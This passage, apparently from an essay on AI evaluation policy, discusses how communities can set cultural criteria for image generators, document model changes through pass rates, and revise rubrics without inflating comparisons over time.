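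Both commitments are voluntary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the existence of any commitments "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Bhatia and colleagues consider the promise on evaluation a major step but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. As for practical work, The Asia Group lists evaluations that Anthropic is developing with three Indian organizations, including Karya, whose data workers helped build Samiksha.

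Developers also describe their testing in the model cards and system cards that accompany a release. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* states that specialist teams, independent of the developers, evaluated the model on representation. Google DeepMind also lists representation among its evaluations of Nano Banana 2, a newer image model. A blind reader can't learn much from a term as broad as "representation," which could refer only to the range of skin tones in a batch of portraits.

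OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) credits the model with much better knowledge of the world and the ability to search the web. Both could help it draw a guide cane, but neither shows that blind people would accept the result. To show that, a system card would have to identify the community and who wrote the criteria, and give the number of images and the pass rate for each criterion, all of which would fit in a short table.

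China's rules on generative AI require cultural testing, but they enforce the state's own criteria. The UN declaration on Indigenous rights supports Indigenous control of cultural heritage, but it isn't a treaty, and its effect depends on national law. A community outside China can't count on a law on AI to make a developer use its criteria, so a contract is a more dependable way to create a duty it can enforce.

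### Evidence that a model changed

To show convincingly that a community had changed a released model, evaluators would have to identify the criterion and the versions before and after, report their pass rates, and show that the model hadn't just improved in general. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 never drew a valid guide cane, while nine of ten canes drawn by its later GPT Image-1 passed the blind participants' rubric. The prompts differed, but the improvement was probably real. The rubric can't have caused it, because the researchers tested a model that OpenAI had already released.

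Other projects also fall short of this standard, because none is a documented case of a community's cultural criteria changing a released model. The filtering test with Community Scorers was a simulation. Public input did lead OpenAI to change its Model Spec, but the changes concerned political content. CIP reports "signals from AI labs" that Samiksha's approach is useful, but doesn't name a model that changed. Companies may have made such changes without publicizing them, but then participants cannot know whether their work mattered.

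Bhatia and colleagues recommend that companies tell communities what they are improving and by how much. The clause on poor results would help by requiring the developer to correct the fault, restrict the feature or publish its reasons for doing neither. If the developer also reran the rubric after each correction and published the results, the community could compare pass rates before and after.

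### Revising the criteria

A rubric can go out of date while a model still scores well on it. Customs change, as with the Punjabi women who no longer cover their heads as their mothers did. Objects change too, and if canes with electronic sensors in a thick, curved grip became common, accurate pictures of them would fail the rule against crooked handles. Image generators also stop making old mistakes and start making new ones.

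Published test items can lose their value because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking, recommends scheduled updates and protected test sets for this reason. A community could likewise publish its rubric and keep some of its prompts private.

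Revising the criteria makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an old image generator passed 40% of the time under the old rubric, and its successor passes 60% under a new one. The developer could advertise a 20-point gain even if the old generator would score 55% under the new rubric. In that case, the model improved by only five points under the new rubric, and the other 15 come from the rubric being easier. Evaluators should therefore keep images from the old generator and rescore them whenever the criteria change.

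The people who revise the criteria should include some who didn't write them. The original participants know why each rule exists, but they may defend a rule that younger members find outdated. Te Hiku calls its terms a "living license" that it will change as it sees fit, which leaves the decision to revise with the community. Developers can reasonably ask for notice of a change so they can plan their tests, but they shouldn't be able to veto it.
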